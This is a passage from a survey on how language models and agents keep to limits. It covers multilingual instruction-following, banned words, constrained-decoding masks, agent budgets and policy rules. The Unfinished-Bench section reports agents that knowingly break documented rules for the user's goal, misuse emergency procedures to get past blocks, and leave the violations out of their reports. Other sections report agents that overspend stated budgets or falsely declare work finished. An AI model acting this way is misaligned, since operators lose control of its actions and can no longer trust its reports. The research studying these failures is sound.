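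Gemini 2.0 Flash satisfied 93.3 percent of the requirements in English and 89.5 percent in Swahili. The smallest Qwen2.5 model tested, with 7 billion parameters, satisfied 87.8 percent in English and 10.0 percent in Swahili. The gap between the languages was wider when a reply had to satisfy every requirement of an instruction. Qwen2.5 72B did so 67.7 percent of the time in English and 10.4 percent in Swahili, and even GPT-4o dropped from 76.9 to 65.6 percent.

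Li and colleagues looked more closely at three of the models and found that compliance with format and numerical limits varied least between languages. Compliance with limits on style, and on the role or setting the model should assume, varied most. This is encouraging for a cap on refunds, but they had left out limits that depend on features of a particular language, including word counts. The numerical limits that remained, such as a number of items, were the ones most likely to be followed equally well across languages.

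### Three explanations for the gap

A model may comply less often in Hindi because it misunderstands the instruction, because it writes Hindi less well, or because the test measures something different in Hindi.

How to count words depends on the language. Splitting text at the spaces works for English, but Chinese puts no spaces between words, so a whole sentence would count as one word. Zhang and colleagues count characters for Chinese instead, so a limit of 256 means a different amount of text in each language. Jayakumar and colleagues replaced IFEval's English tool for splitting words and sentences with one for Indic scripts. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), a test in Chinese and English, also accounts for differences between the languages in its checking rules.

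Capital letters are a harder case because Devanagari, the script of Hindi, has none. Jayakumar and colleagues added "Respond in English" to the Hindi prompts that demand capitals. This makes the limit meaningful, but it adds a second limit that the English prompts don't need, since models normally answer them in English.

Translation can also change a limit accidentally. One English prompt required both "mom" and "mother", but its Hindi translation required the same word twice. Another prompt asked for a German translation of a Chinese sentence without the word "heute" (today). The translation program also translated the forbidden word into Hindi, so a German answer that used "heute" would have passed. Translation errors can therefore raise scores as well as lower them. Jayakumar and colleagues found these errors while building the test and repaired or dropped such prompts.

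Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of translation by comparing machine-translated prompts with versions they had adapted to the local culture. The adaptation made little difference in Arabic and Chinese. In Yoruba, models satisfied all limits in 22.1 percent of the adapted prompts and 19.8 percent of the machine-translated ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 7.1 points with the adapted prompts. Zeng and colleagues claim in their summary that translated data underestimates accuracy by 7 to 22 percent, but their detailed results don't clearly support this. Either way, the effect is small compared with the 47-point gap between English and Yoruba.

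Jayakumar and colleagues also tried a method without translation. They searched Indic texts for passages that already met a limit, such as using a certain word exactly four times, and had Gemini 2.5 write a prompt that each passage could answer. Real writers have therefore met every limit. But each language has its own prompts, so the scores aren't comparable across languages.

Gemini 3 Pro satisfied 62.6 percent of these prompts and Llama 3.1 8B satisfied 64.1 percent, although they had scored 90.0 and 38.2 percent on the translated ones. The small Llama model probably isn't better at following limits in these languages. Gemini may have scored lower because stronger models write longer replies, which gives them more chances to use a required word too many times.

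Prompts in an Indic language that require an English answer help separate understanding from writing, because poor Hindi prose can't explain a bad result. The gap for Hindi was largest on these prompts, at 28 points, compared with 11 to 16 for other kinds of limit. Across Indic languages, the gap exceeded 50 points for the Llama and Aya models but was 8 for Gemma. Some replies were in the language of the prompt, and others were in English but got the capitals wrong. The added instruction to respond in English probably accounts for part of the gap, but weaker models also seem to have trouble with the instruction itself, as they did in Sun and colleagues' test.

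| Design | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Only the instruction changes language (Sun and colleagues) | Weaker writing; units that don't carry over | Misunderstanding; a badly translated instruction |
| Indic prompt, English answer (Jayakumar and colleagues) | Weaker writing | Misunderstanding; the added limit |
| Same English questions for every reply, no word counts or capitals (Li and colleagues) | Most units that don't carry over | Misunderstanding; weaker writing |
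| Machine-translated against adapted prompts (Zeng and colleagues) | Machine translation as the main cause | Misunderstanding; weaker writing |
| Prompts built from local texts (Jayakumar and colleagues) | Unnatural translated limits | The size of any gap, since the prompts differ |

### Forbidding the words of a related language

Tulu, spoken by over two million people in southern India, is an extreme case of a language that models write badly. Their training data contains almost no Tulu but a good deal of Kannada, a related language from the same region, and they tend to answer in Kannada when asked for Tulu. In *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu*, Devadiga and Chopra (2026) tried to prevent this with a categorical limit. They listed 50 common Kannada words in the prompt, told the model never to use them, and gave the Tulu word for each.

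They measured the share of replies that contained at least one of the 50 words.

| Prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to answer in Tulu | 75% | 80% | 82% |
| With grammar rules | 28% | 32% | 35% |
| With grammar rules and the ban | 10% | 12% | 15% |
| Full prompt, with examples and a self-check | 5% | 7% | 6% |
| Full prompt without the ban | 18% | 23% | 21% |

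The ban lowered the rate in all three models, and removing it from the full prompt raised the rate by 13 to 16 points. The measure covers only the forbidden words, so a reply full of other Kannada words would pass. But three native speakers rated the full system's vocabulary 4.4 out of 5, up from 1.7, so the improvement probably extended to words not on the list. They rated its fluency lower, at 3.6.

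A ban seems to work best when the model knows what to write instead. When Devadiga and Chopra replaced the Tulu grammar rules with deliberately false ones, Gemini's rate of forbidden words rose from 5 to 32 percent. The false rules did not encourage the forbidden words, but they left the model with less usable Tulu to write instead.

They also tested several decoding controls, but only with Llama. What they call hard constraints left forbidden words in 12 percent of replies, compared with 6 percent for the full prompt on the same model. The two methods apparently didn't ban the same words in the same way, so this result isn't strong evidence against constrained decoding. A mask that excluded all 50 words should leave none in the replies, and Devadiga and Chopra don't explain the remaining 12 percent. The mask may have missed alternative spellings, or other ways of building the same word from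 tokens.

### What a mask would change

No published study seems to have tested the same limits in several languages both with and without constrained decoding. We can therefore only infer whether it would close the gap between languages, though experiments support some steps of that inference.

The formal rule behind a mask does not depend on the language of the prompt. If the refund field accepts only whole numbers from 1 to 50, the model cannot enter 75 there, whether the complaint is in Hindi or English. For a limit like this, the gap in compliance between languages should disappear, even if the model reads Hindi badly.

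Numbers in ordinary text are harder to check. Suppose the shop also wants to stop the agent from promising large sums in its messages. A rule that matches only the digits 0 to 9 will miss ७५, which is 75 in Devanagari digits. One of Jayakumar and colleagues' translated prompts, for example, uses a Devanagari 8 in its limit. In German, fifteen hundred is written "1.500", which a rule for English numbers would treat as one and a half and allow. Whoever writes the rule has to anticipate such cases. A JSON number field avoids the problem because JSON numbers use only the digits 0 to 9 and always use a point as the decimal mark.

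Forbidden words need similar care because in many languages a word's form changes with its role in the sentence. A ban on the German "Kauf" (purchase) does not catch the plural "Käufe". Sun and colleagues had the opposite problem when their program rejected glossary terms that a translation had correctly inflected, and they solved it by having a language model review the rejected replies. A mask allows or blocks each token as the reply is generated, so the rule would have to list all the forms beforehand.

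Even a complete list can fail if the mask handles characters incorrectly. Computers usually store text in UTF-8, where an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and, as *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) notes, a character in Devanagari, Tamil, Thai or Chinese takes three. Many tokenizers work on bytes and can split such a character between tokens. A mask that checks whole characters cannot check a token that contains only part of one. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) found that the constrained-decoding tools Synchromesh and SynCode had problems with rules containing characters outside the basic English set.

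*CHERRY* (2026) shows how text can get past a mask in this way. In one test, a model received a Korean prompt while a mask meant to keep its reply in Latin script excluded every token made up of Korean characters. The reply still contained 9 Korean characters, down from 46 without the mask. The model assembled the 9 from character fragments, which the developers had deliberately left available.

Masks can enforce a script more easily than a language. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) sorts tokens into four groups: Chinese and Japanese, Latin script, symbols, and everything else. It can stop a Hindi reply from switching to Chinese, but not a French reply from switching to English. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) raises the scores of tokens in the wanted language instead of excluding the rest, but it also identifies those tokens by their characters. Neither method could keep Kannada words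 out of a Tulu text written in Kannada script.

Rules specific to one language can work well, though, when someone writes them. *Chandomitra* (2025) tested models on turning descriptions into Sanskrit verse with a fixed metre. With a prompt alone, GPT-4o got the metre fully right 31.2 percent of the time, while a much smaller model with constrained decoding did so 99.9 percent of the time. The smaller model also had extra training for the task, so the comparison isn't controlled. Still, Sanskrit had the lowest average score of Jayakumar and colleagues' 14 languages, so a mask can evidently enforce a demanding rule even in a language where prompts work poorly.

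Constrained decoding may help the refund agent most in its choice of action. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) describes a common error in which a model picks the right tool and fields but fills in a value in the wrong language. An agent that reads a Hindi complaint might write the Hindi word for "refund" where the shop's software expects the English one. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026), drawing on other researchers' tests, reports that such values cause significantly more failed tool calls in languages other than English. A schema that permits only "refund", "exchange" and "escalate" prevents this error.

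Constrained decoding does not prevent the agent from choosing "exchange" for a customer who asked for a refund. If the model misunderstood the complaint, the mask turns an invalid answer into a valid but wrong one, which is harder to notice. Replying in the expected language doesn't guarantee that the agent completes the task either. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of agents in Southeast Asian languages, compared how often agents replied in the expected language with how often they completed a task in all three attempts. Over 168 runs, the two were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07.

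## Agents told to keep within budgets and rules

A limit on actions is harder for a model to keep than a limit on text. The refund agent may issue three refunds a day, so it has to know how many it has already issued. It also has to comply every time, because an employee can shorten a reply that runs to 210 words but can't stop a fourth refund that has already left the shop's account.

An agent can exceed a limit on refunds because it miscounts them or never counts them. It can also have the correct count and still exceed the limit because it gives priority to the customer's request. A program that counts refunds and writes the tally into the prompt would fix the first problem but not the second. Many trials record only that an agent broke the limit, so the most informative ones are designed to rule out one of these reasons.

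### From single actions to whole runs

Small violation rates add up over a run, as they do over the refund agent's 40 actions a day. If an agent complies in 99 percent of its actions and violations are independent, about 37 percent of 100-action runs (0.99^100) contain no violation. For 99 percent of such runs to be free of violations, the agent would have to comply in 99.99 percent of its actions.

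Real violations aren't independent, so an average compliance rate of 99 percent per action is compatible with very different shares of runs without a violation. For example, an agent might never break the limit on nine days out of ten, then break it in a tenth of its actions on the tenth day because something confuses it. It would comply in 99 percent of its actions overall, and 90 percent of its days would be free of violations. Violations are likely to cluster like this because the agent rereads its own earlier text at every step, so an early misreading of the policy tends to last. Some tasks also give the agent more reason to break a limit than others.

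With running limits, the per-action rate can mislead in the other direction. An agent that ignores a limit of three refunds a day and issues four among its 40 daily actions breaks the limit every day, yet 39 of its actions, or 97.5 percent, comply. The first three refunds count as compliant even though they couldn't have broken the limit. For budgets, the useful figures are the share of runs that end within the limit and the size of the overruns.

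### A budget for web searches

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested whether models keep to a budget that nobody enforces. They gave six open models and GPT-5.5 a web search tool and 500 questions, each asking for a paragraph about something mentioned in real chat logs. In the budget tests, the prompt gave a total budget of $10,000 and a price per search. They varied the price to change how many searches the model could afford, such as 400 searches at $25 each.

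The model saw one question at a time. Before each question, the harness updated the prompt with the number of questions answered and searches made so far, so the model never had to remember anything. One version of the prompt also gave the number of searches left. In the other, the model had to work that out from the price and the number of searches made. The harness counted the searches but did not block any.

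When the prompt gave the number of searches left, most of the six open models searched less as the price rose, but they still systematically exceeded the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to the permitted number, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-30B-IT often exceeded it even at prices above $50, which allowed fewer than 200 searches. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 3.1 barely reacted to the price. When the models had to work out the remaining number themselves, none of them controlled how much they searched. These findings do not include GPT-5.5, by far the strongest of the seven models.

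Some of the better results reflect how often a model searches by default more than how well it follows limits. With no price in the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B searched on only 30 percent of the questions, so it could stay within a budget covering 40 percent without searching less. Gemma and Qwen3-30B-IT searched on over 90 percent under the same condition, so they had to cut back much more to stay within that budget.

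The models did better with the prompt that required no arithmetic, which shows that losing track of the count is part of the problem. It can't be the whole problem, because they also exceeded the limit when the prompt gave the exact number of searches left. However, the prompt didn't include an instruction to stop at zero. Its only rule about when to search was to do so when outside information was necessary, so a model that kept searching may have been following that rule. A clear ban on further searches might have worked better.

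The models also spent their searches on the wrong questions. Wu and colleagues ranked the questions by how much a search improved each answer, and the models' choices matched this ranking poorly. The researchers then had a program assign the searches instead. A small classifier used the model's internal activations to predict whether the model could answer without help, and the program gave the available searches to the questions with the greatest predicted need. With a budget that covered 40 percent of the questions, this raised the accuracy score from 0.74 to 0.78 for Qwen3-30B-IT and from 0.67 to 0.71 for Gemma, and left GPT-OSS-120B at 0.72. The program also counted the searches, so these runs could not go over budget.

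### Telling a coding agent its budget

If the harness enforces a budget, the agent cannot overspend, but knowing the budget might still help it plan. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* by comparing a sentence about the budget with a placebo, a sentence of similar length unrelated to budgets.

The agent had to repair a short Python function. At each turn it submitted a complete program, and the harness ran hidden tests and reported how many had passed, but not which. The budget was 1,532 tokens, about enough for two attempts. The token count for each turn included the whole conversation so far as well as the new text, so later attempts used more tokens than earlier ones. When the budget was enforced, the harness ended the run as soon as the next turn might exceed it.

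The main experiment ran each of 136 repair tasks four times under each of five conditions, for 544 runs per condition. As a placebo, the agent was told that the task was one item in a batch of automated program-repair evaluations.

| Sentence in the prompt | Cap enforced? | Tasks solved | Mean tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| Budget | No | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
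| None | Yes | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Placebo | Yes | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Budget | Yes | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

Only the second row tests whether agents obey a stated budget, because those agents knew the budget but faced no cap. They used 9,281 tokens on average, six times the budget and only 8 percent less than agents that weren't told about one.

A minority of very long runs dominates these two averages. Runs without a cap still ended at a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens. Without the budget sentence, 136 runs reached that ceiling. With it, 121 did, each going far beyond a budget that was in its prompt throughout. If each of the 136 runs used about 35,000 tokens, they account for about 8,750 of the first row's average of 10,088 tokens. Having 15 fewer of them would lower the average by about 965 tokens, more than the difference between the rows. So the budget sentence probably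 didn't make the typical run shorter. At most, it made such long runs slightly rarer, reducing their share from 25 to 22 percent.

Even this small effect may not come from the content of the sentence. With the cap enforced, agents that knew the budget solved 4.4 percentage points more tasks than agents given no extra sentence, but agents given the placebo solved 7.2 points more. The budget sentence therefore did 2.8 points worse than the placebo, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 0.7 points better. Nabi and colleagues didn't test the placebo without a cap, so it is unknown whether it would have reduced token use as much as the budget sentence did.

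The reason an unrelated sentence helps is unclear. Any addition to a short prompt may change the model's output a little, or the mention of an evaluation may have made the agent more careful. The experiment had only one placebo, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

Other ways of communicating the budget did no better. With a countdown of the remaining tokens at every turn, the agent solved 58.0 percent of tasks, compared with 58.7 percent with a neutral line in the same place. It solved 56.5 percent when told to plan its work and 54.3 percent when warned that the run would end if it went over budget. With a tighter cap of 1,000 tokens, the agent did 4.2 points worse with the budget sentence than with the placebo, and this time the confidence interval just excluded zero.

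The cap alone, with no added sentence in the prompt, lowered the share of solved tasks by 20 percentage points and cut the tokens spent per solved task to about a twelfth. A company that pays for tokens might accept that trade.

The experiment was narrow. All five conditions used a single open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, in a compressed version. A second open model, with 4 billion parameters, solved 11 percent of its tasks without a cap and none with a cap, so its results can't show whether the budget sentence had an effect. Nabi and colleagues had planned to test a leading commercial model on larger software projects but lacked the money. The tasks also left the agent little to plan. It had to submit a whole program each time, and its budget allowed about two submissions, so it had little chance to save tokens.

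### Whether a larger budget changes what agents do

A budget is more useful to an agent when it can choose between actions that use different amounts of it. In *EcoAgent-Bench*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave agents 304 tasks, mostly questions to research. Searching local files uses 18 units of a task's budget, a web search uses 70, and handing the question to a research agent uses 260. An answer counts only if it is correct and within the task's budget.

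In 115 of the tasks, the agent can find the answer only by paying for the research agent, which brings the total cost to about 322 units. GPT-5.4 attempted each of these tasks with three budgets. With 202 units, it could not afford the research agent and never used it. With 370 units, it could afford the research agent and used it once. With 644 units, twice what was needed, it used the research agent in three of the 115 tasks. In most attempts, GPT-5.4 made no tool calls.

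Another 72 tasks need only a small search. The best plan for these tasks is the same whatever the budget, but the agents spent more when their budgets were larger.

| Budget | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 34 | 122 | 116 |
| 240 | 62 | 161 | 191 |
| 480 | 90 | 191 | 248 |

The table gives average spending per task. At the lowest budget, Sonnet and Gemini exceeded the limit on average. At the highest budget, Gemini called the research agent in 19.4 percent of the tasks, although it could already have found the answer cheaply.

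GPT-5.4 had the fewest budget violations of the three models, but it solved only 3.9 percent of all 304 tasks within budget because it tended to guess or give up early. *EcoAgent-Bench* distinguishes staying under a budget from using the budget to decide what to do, and GPT-5.4 did only the first. The results come from one attempt per task and budget, and the prices are invented, so the results are better evidence of how agents respond to a budget than of what agents would cost a business.

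### Predicting the remaining cost

To plan within a budget, an agent has to estimate how much more the job will use. A harness can easily report how much the agent has used so far, but not how much it still needs. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well five models make this estimate. They recorded each model working without a budget, then replayed the run up to each step and told the model what it had used so far. At each step, they asked the model to either give a range for how much more it would use or state that it could no longer finish the task.

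The tasks were the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, multi-step information searches, repairs to real software, and managing a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result for the ranges, with 50.2 percent of its ranges on the warehouse task containing the true remaining cost. On software repairs, 44.3 percent of GPT-5.2 Instant's ranges contained it, compared with 30.3 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's, although Opus completed more of the repairs. Across all the tasks, how well a model did a job was only weakly related to how well it estimated the job's cost.

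All five models also underestimated how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it, on all four kinds of task. In runs that failed, they still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget, and their predictions fell sharply only in the last fifth. An agent with this bias will start work that it can't finish within its budget, even if it is trying to stay within it. This is a third way to break a limit, besides losing track of how much has been used and ignoring the limit.

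Even these poor estimates are useful to a harness. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the harness had ended each run when the model first declared the task impossible.

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms, as a share of steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
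| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

Overall success fell by only 1.6 to 4.2 points, even though the false alarm rate was several percent per step and one false alarm is enough to end a run that would have succeeded. So the false alarms were probably concentrated in a few runs, as violations of a limit tend to be.

After fine-tuning on Sokoban, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was right about 90 percent of the time when predicting whether it would finish, up from 25.5 percent. Only 47 percent of its estimated ranges for resource use were correct, up from 10.5 percent. Models trained on one kind of task kept only 17 to 36 percent of their trained score when tested on another.

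### Running out before the work is done

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tests capable agents that have a firm budget and plenty of freedom in how to use it. Each agent had to label between 2.6 and 5.6 million items, for example by judging whether a product matched a shopper's search. It had ten hours and 5 million tokens, far too few to read every item, so it had to build something to do the labeling, such as a small model or a set of rules. It could check its remaining tokens at any time and was warned that the harness would stop it at the limit.

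Ten models did each of three tasks twice, for a total of 60 runs. The harness stopped 21 runs at the token limit, eight of them before the model had delivered the required file. Four of those eight were GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one run, it wrote that it should watch the budget, then launched a script that labelled thousands of items through separate calls to the model, and the budget ran out soon afterwards.

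This agent knew the limit, could look up its balance and had just reminded itself to be careful. Its mistake was committing to a large expense in a single action without working out the price. A countdown in the prompt would not have helped, because the script spent the money between two of the agent's steps. The same could happen to a shop that lets its agent issue refunds in batches.

Sonthalia and colleagues then repeated the 21 runs with the automatic stop switched off but the budget still stated in the instructions. On detecting machine-written text, Opus 5's average score rose from 0.713 to 0.929 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.500 to 0.800. On the shopping task, Sol gained only 0.074. Agents did worse than the same model labelling items one at a time in 48 of the 60 runs before the change and 47 after it.

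These gains probably overstate how much the stop hurt the agents' results. The 21 runs included the eight that had delivered nothing, and repeating a failed run will often produce a better result by luck alone. Sonthalia and colleagues did not also repeat the same runs with the stop left on, which would be necessary to measure its effect.

Staying within the budget didn't guarantee good work. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used only about 1 percent of its token budget. It read the first 49 lines of a file with millions of lines, ignored a notice that there was more, labelled those 49 and declared the job finished.

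### Policies in the prompt

Besides budgets, employers give agents many categorical rules, such as never to refund gift cards or cancel certain tickets. The best-known test of agents with rules like these is tau-bench, which Yao and colleagues released in 2024. The agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline, with a policy document in its prompt, and another language model plays the customer. GPT-4o, then among the best models, completed fewer than half of the tasks. When it tried each shop task eight times, it succeeded every time on fewer than a quarter of them.

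Such scores mainly reflect whether the shop's database ends up as it should, although people often cite them as evidence of how well agents follow policy. An agent that grants a forbidden refund fails, but so does one that obeys every rule and exchanges a shirt for the wrong size. The score can also miss violations, because an agent that changes an order without asking the customer for a confirmation the policy requires can still leave the database correct. Tau-bench therefore shows that agents often fail to do the right thing under a policy, and that they do so inconsistently, but it does not measure how often they break the policy.

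### Rules that block the goal

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents obey rules, using 97 office scenarios in which the agent can fully complete its task only by breaking one. In one scenario, the agent has to make a set of payments. The company requires two signatures for each payment, but one of them has only a single signature. An obedient agent makes the other payments, stops and reports back. A program checks the tools' logs and the final state of the records to see whether the agent touched the item the rule protects.

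Each scenario has two main versions. In one, the user states the rule when assigning the task. In the other, the task refers to an internal document that contains the rule, and the agent learns from its work tools which items the rule covers. In both versions, the user has no authority to lift the rule and is away while the agent works.

Lee and colleagues also varied how hard the harness pushed the agent to finish. In the persistent condition, the agent was instructed to keep working until the task was complete, and whenever it stopped early, the harness sent a message to continue, up to six times. Each message was labeled as not coming from the user. The table gives the share of runs with a violation, averaged over 12 open models.

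| Where the rule is | Without the push to finish | With the push to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The models differed widely in how often they broke documented rules. With the push to finish, GPT-OSS-120B broke 89.7 percent of them and GLM 5.3 broke 1.0 percent. Without the push, six models broke 50 to 66 percent and the other six broke 0.5 to 6.2 percent. But all 12 broke documented rules more often than rules the user had stated.

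The agents had usually seen the documented rules they broke. In 98.3 percent of these violations under the push to finish, the relevant section had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. Lee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 read a sample of the transcripts, and in 87 of 98 such violations the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. Agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason for overriding a rule. Many got around a block by using an emergency procedure when its conditions were not met.

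This is the clearest evidence that agents sometimes choose the goal over the limit, because the rule was plainly visible and following it required no counting. Kruthof found something similar in conversations, where models restated limits accurately and then broke them.

The comparison between documents and instructions is less well controlled, because the user's instruction also specified which items the rule covered, while agents with the document had to work that out by combining the rule with what the tools displayed. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents give more weight to rules in the user's instruction. But some agents with the document may have known the rule and not realised that it applied to the payment they were handling, rather than deciding to disobey it.

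Pushing agents to finish raised violations in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position. The main cause was the instruction to finish, not the repeated reminders. Half of the runs that broke a rule only when pushed did so before the harness had sent any reminder. When the harness sent only the label, without an instruction to continue, the violation rate barely changed. Such instructions are common in prompts for agents that work unattended.

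These percentages don't predict how often an agent breaks rules in ordinary work, where most tasks don't conflict with a rule. The test also covers only open models. The refund shop's agent is more likely to exceed a cap that appears only in a staff handbook it can look up than the same cap in its instructions, especially if those instructions also tell it to resolve every complaint.

The shop also shouldn't rely on the agent to report its own violations. Lee and colleagues found that agents' final reports often did not mention them. Similarly, the checklists in Kruthof's test marked broken limits as satisfied.

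## What token masking guarantees, by formal argument

Testing measures compliance only for the prompts and models tested, and a new prompt may get a different result. With constrained decoding, we can prove that certain outputs are impossible for any model and any prompt. We can also prove that masking changes the probabilities of the permitted outputs, sometimes for the worse.

### From a rule to a mask

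Before the model writes anything, a program compiles the limit into a form it can check one character at a time. For simple limits, this form is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states. For each state, it lists which characters may come next, which state each one leads to, and whether the text may end there. The automaton for whole numbers from 1 to 50 needs only four states.

| State | Number so far | Digits permitted next | Can the number end here? |
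|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 1 to 9 | No |
| A | 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 0 to 9 | Yes |
| B | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| C | 6 to 9, or 10 to 50 | None | Yes |

Four states are enough because the automaton only has to track what affects the next digit. After a 7 or a 38, for example, the number has to end, so both lead to state C.

A list of permitted words becomes a prefix tree, in which words share a path until their letters differ. For "refund", "exchange" and "escalate", the first letter must be r or e. After an r, the only possible word is "refund". After an e, the next letter must be x or s, which determines the word.

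A finite automaton can't track unlimited nesting, such as JSON objects inside other JSON objects. For such formats, engines use a stack that records which brackets are still open and a context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules like those that define programming languages. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that two grammars that permit the same texts always produce the same masks, but one may be much slower. They compare two grammars that both permit every string of a's and b's. The work per token stays constant with the first grammar, but grows with the square of the text's length with the second if the engine keeps track of every way to parse the text.

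Once the program has compiled the rule, generation repeats four steps:

1. The model computes a probability for every token.
2. The engine follows each token's characters through the automaton from the current state. It permits the token if the resulting text can still be extended to a permitted output. It permits the end token only if the text already is a permitted output.
3. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again. This is called renormalisation.
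4. The decoder chooses a token, and the engine moves to the state that the token leads to.

Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024) describe essentially this loop as the standard method in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that the fourth step works with greedy decoding as well as random sampling.

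*Prompting Is Programming* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2022) introduced LMQL, an early query language for language models that spares programmers from working with tokens themselves. The programmer writes a text with gaps for the model to fill and adds conditions in ordinary terms, such as that an entry has at most two words or comes from a list of travel items. LMQL translates these conditions into masks for whichever model is in use.

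### Soundness and completeness

A mask is sound if every finished output satisfies the limit. It is complete if it never blocks a token that could still lead to a permitted output. If a mask allowed the refund agent to write only the number 1, it would be sound but not complete, because the agent could never refund 20 dollars. A mask that blocks nothing is complete but not sound, because it also allows outputs that break the limit.

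Alpay and Senturk prove that token masking is sound, meaning that any output that finishes with the end token is within the limit. This holds because every token the decoder chooses leaves a text that can still become a permitted output, and the decoder can choose the end token only when the text is already permitted.

This argument doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, so it holds for a weak model, a prompt in Tulu, or a customer who has spent an hour arguing for a larger refund. In experiments by Maninger and colleagues, masking with regular expressions translated from web service specifications reduced the number of illegal addresses and arguments to zero, as the argument predicts.

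One of the guarantee's three conditions is that the rule is correct, because the mask enforces the rule as the programmer wrote it. Suppose the programmer permits amounts from 1 to 5,000, meaning cents, but the payment system reads the number as dollars. The mask will then always enforce a limit of 5,000 dollars instead of the intended 50 dollars.

The output also has to finish. Developers usually cap the number of tokens, and a model can reach that cap with its output incomplete, even if every token was permitted. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026), Dang, Song and colleagues give the example of a tool call in which the model keeps opening brackets and never closes them. When they tested JSON tool calls, ordinary masking produced a valid output about 95 percent of the time. They then made the mask also block any token that would leave too few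 tokens to reach a permitted end. This raised the share to 100 percent and barely slowed generation, which took 1.10 times as long as without any mask, compared with 1.08 times for ordinary masking. A refund amount can't keep growing like the tool call, since no permitted number has more than two digits.

The last condition is that the engine can tell whether an unfinished text can still become a permitted one. Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difficulty in *ChopChop* with a rule that permits only sums of odd numbers with an even total. After "1+2", the mask must allow another digit, because the 2 may be the first digit of 221 and 1+221 is permitted. It must block a second plus sign, because that would fix the 2 as a complete number, and 2 is even.

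For rules about the meaning of a program, this check can be impossible even when checking a finished text is easy. Nagy and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can solve it for every rule, so their system relies on approximations. If an engine blocks tokens when the approximation is inconclusive, it loses completeness. If it allows them, it may reach a point where no permitted token is left. The refund agent's cap and list of actions avoid this problem because a small automaton can perform the check at every step.

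### How a refund of 90 becomes a refund of 9

A sound and complete mask can still produce strange results. Suppose the refund agent writes amounts with one digit per token. Its first digit is 2 with probability 0.2 or 9 with probability 0.8. After that digit, it adds a 0 with probability 0.9 or stops with probability 0.1. It always stops after two digits.

| Amount | No mask | Mask | Exact conditioning |
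|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 2% | 7.1% |
| 9 | 8% | 80% | 28.6% |
| 20 | 18% | 18% | 64.3% |
| 90 | 72% | 0% | 0% |

Without a mask, 28 percent of the amounts are within the limit of 50 dollars. The mask raises this to 100 percent, but it does so by turning refunds of 90 dollars into refunds of 9 dollars. It allows 9 as the first digit because 9 is a permitted amount. It then blocks the 0 at the second digit, when the decoder can no longer change the 9.

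Exact conditioning, shown in the last column, removes the forbidden amounts and keeps the proportions among the permitted ones. In the unmasked model, 20 is more than twice as likely as 9. Conditioning preserves that ratio, but masking makes 9 more likely than 20. Greedy decoding with the mask would always produce 9, even though 20 is the most probable permitted amount in the unmasked model.

The shop may not want exact conditioning either. If the agent is inclined to refund 90 dollars, the item is probably expensive, so the shop would prefer a refund of 50 or an escalation. Neither method can produce 50 here, because the model gives it a probability of zero. Stating the cap in the prompt might raise that probability, which is a good reason to keep it there even when a mask enforces the limit.

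The distortion in this example comes from splitting numbers into digits. If the tokenizer had a single token for each amount, the mask would remove 90 directly, instead of after the decoder had chosen 9 as the first digit. Masking and exact conditioning would then give the same result.

Lists have the same problem when their entries take several tokens. Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, describe a shop that asks a model to recommend soccer shoes from its catalogue. The catalogue contains "soccer gloves" and "used soccer shoes" but not "soccer shoes". Without a mask, the model would write "used soccer shoes" 32.4 percent of the time and "soccer gloves" 6 percent of the time. With the mask, the model starts with "soccer" 60 percent of the time and then has to continue with "gloves". It recommends the used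 shoes only 36 percent of the time. In the same way, a refund agent that starts to write "explain" could end up with "exchange".

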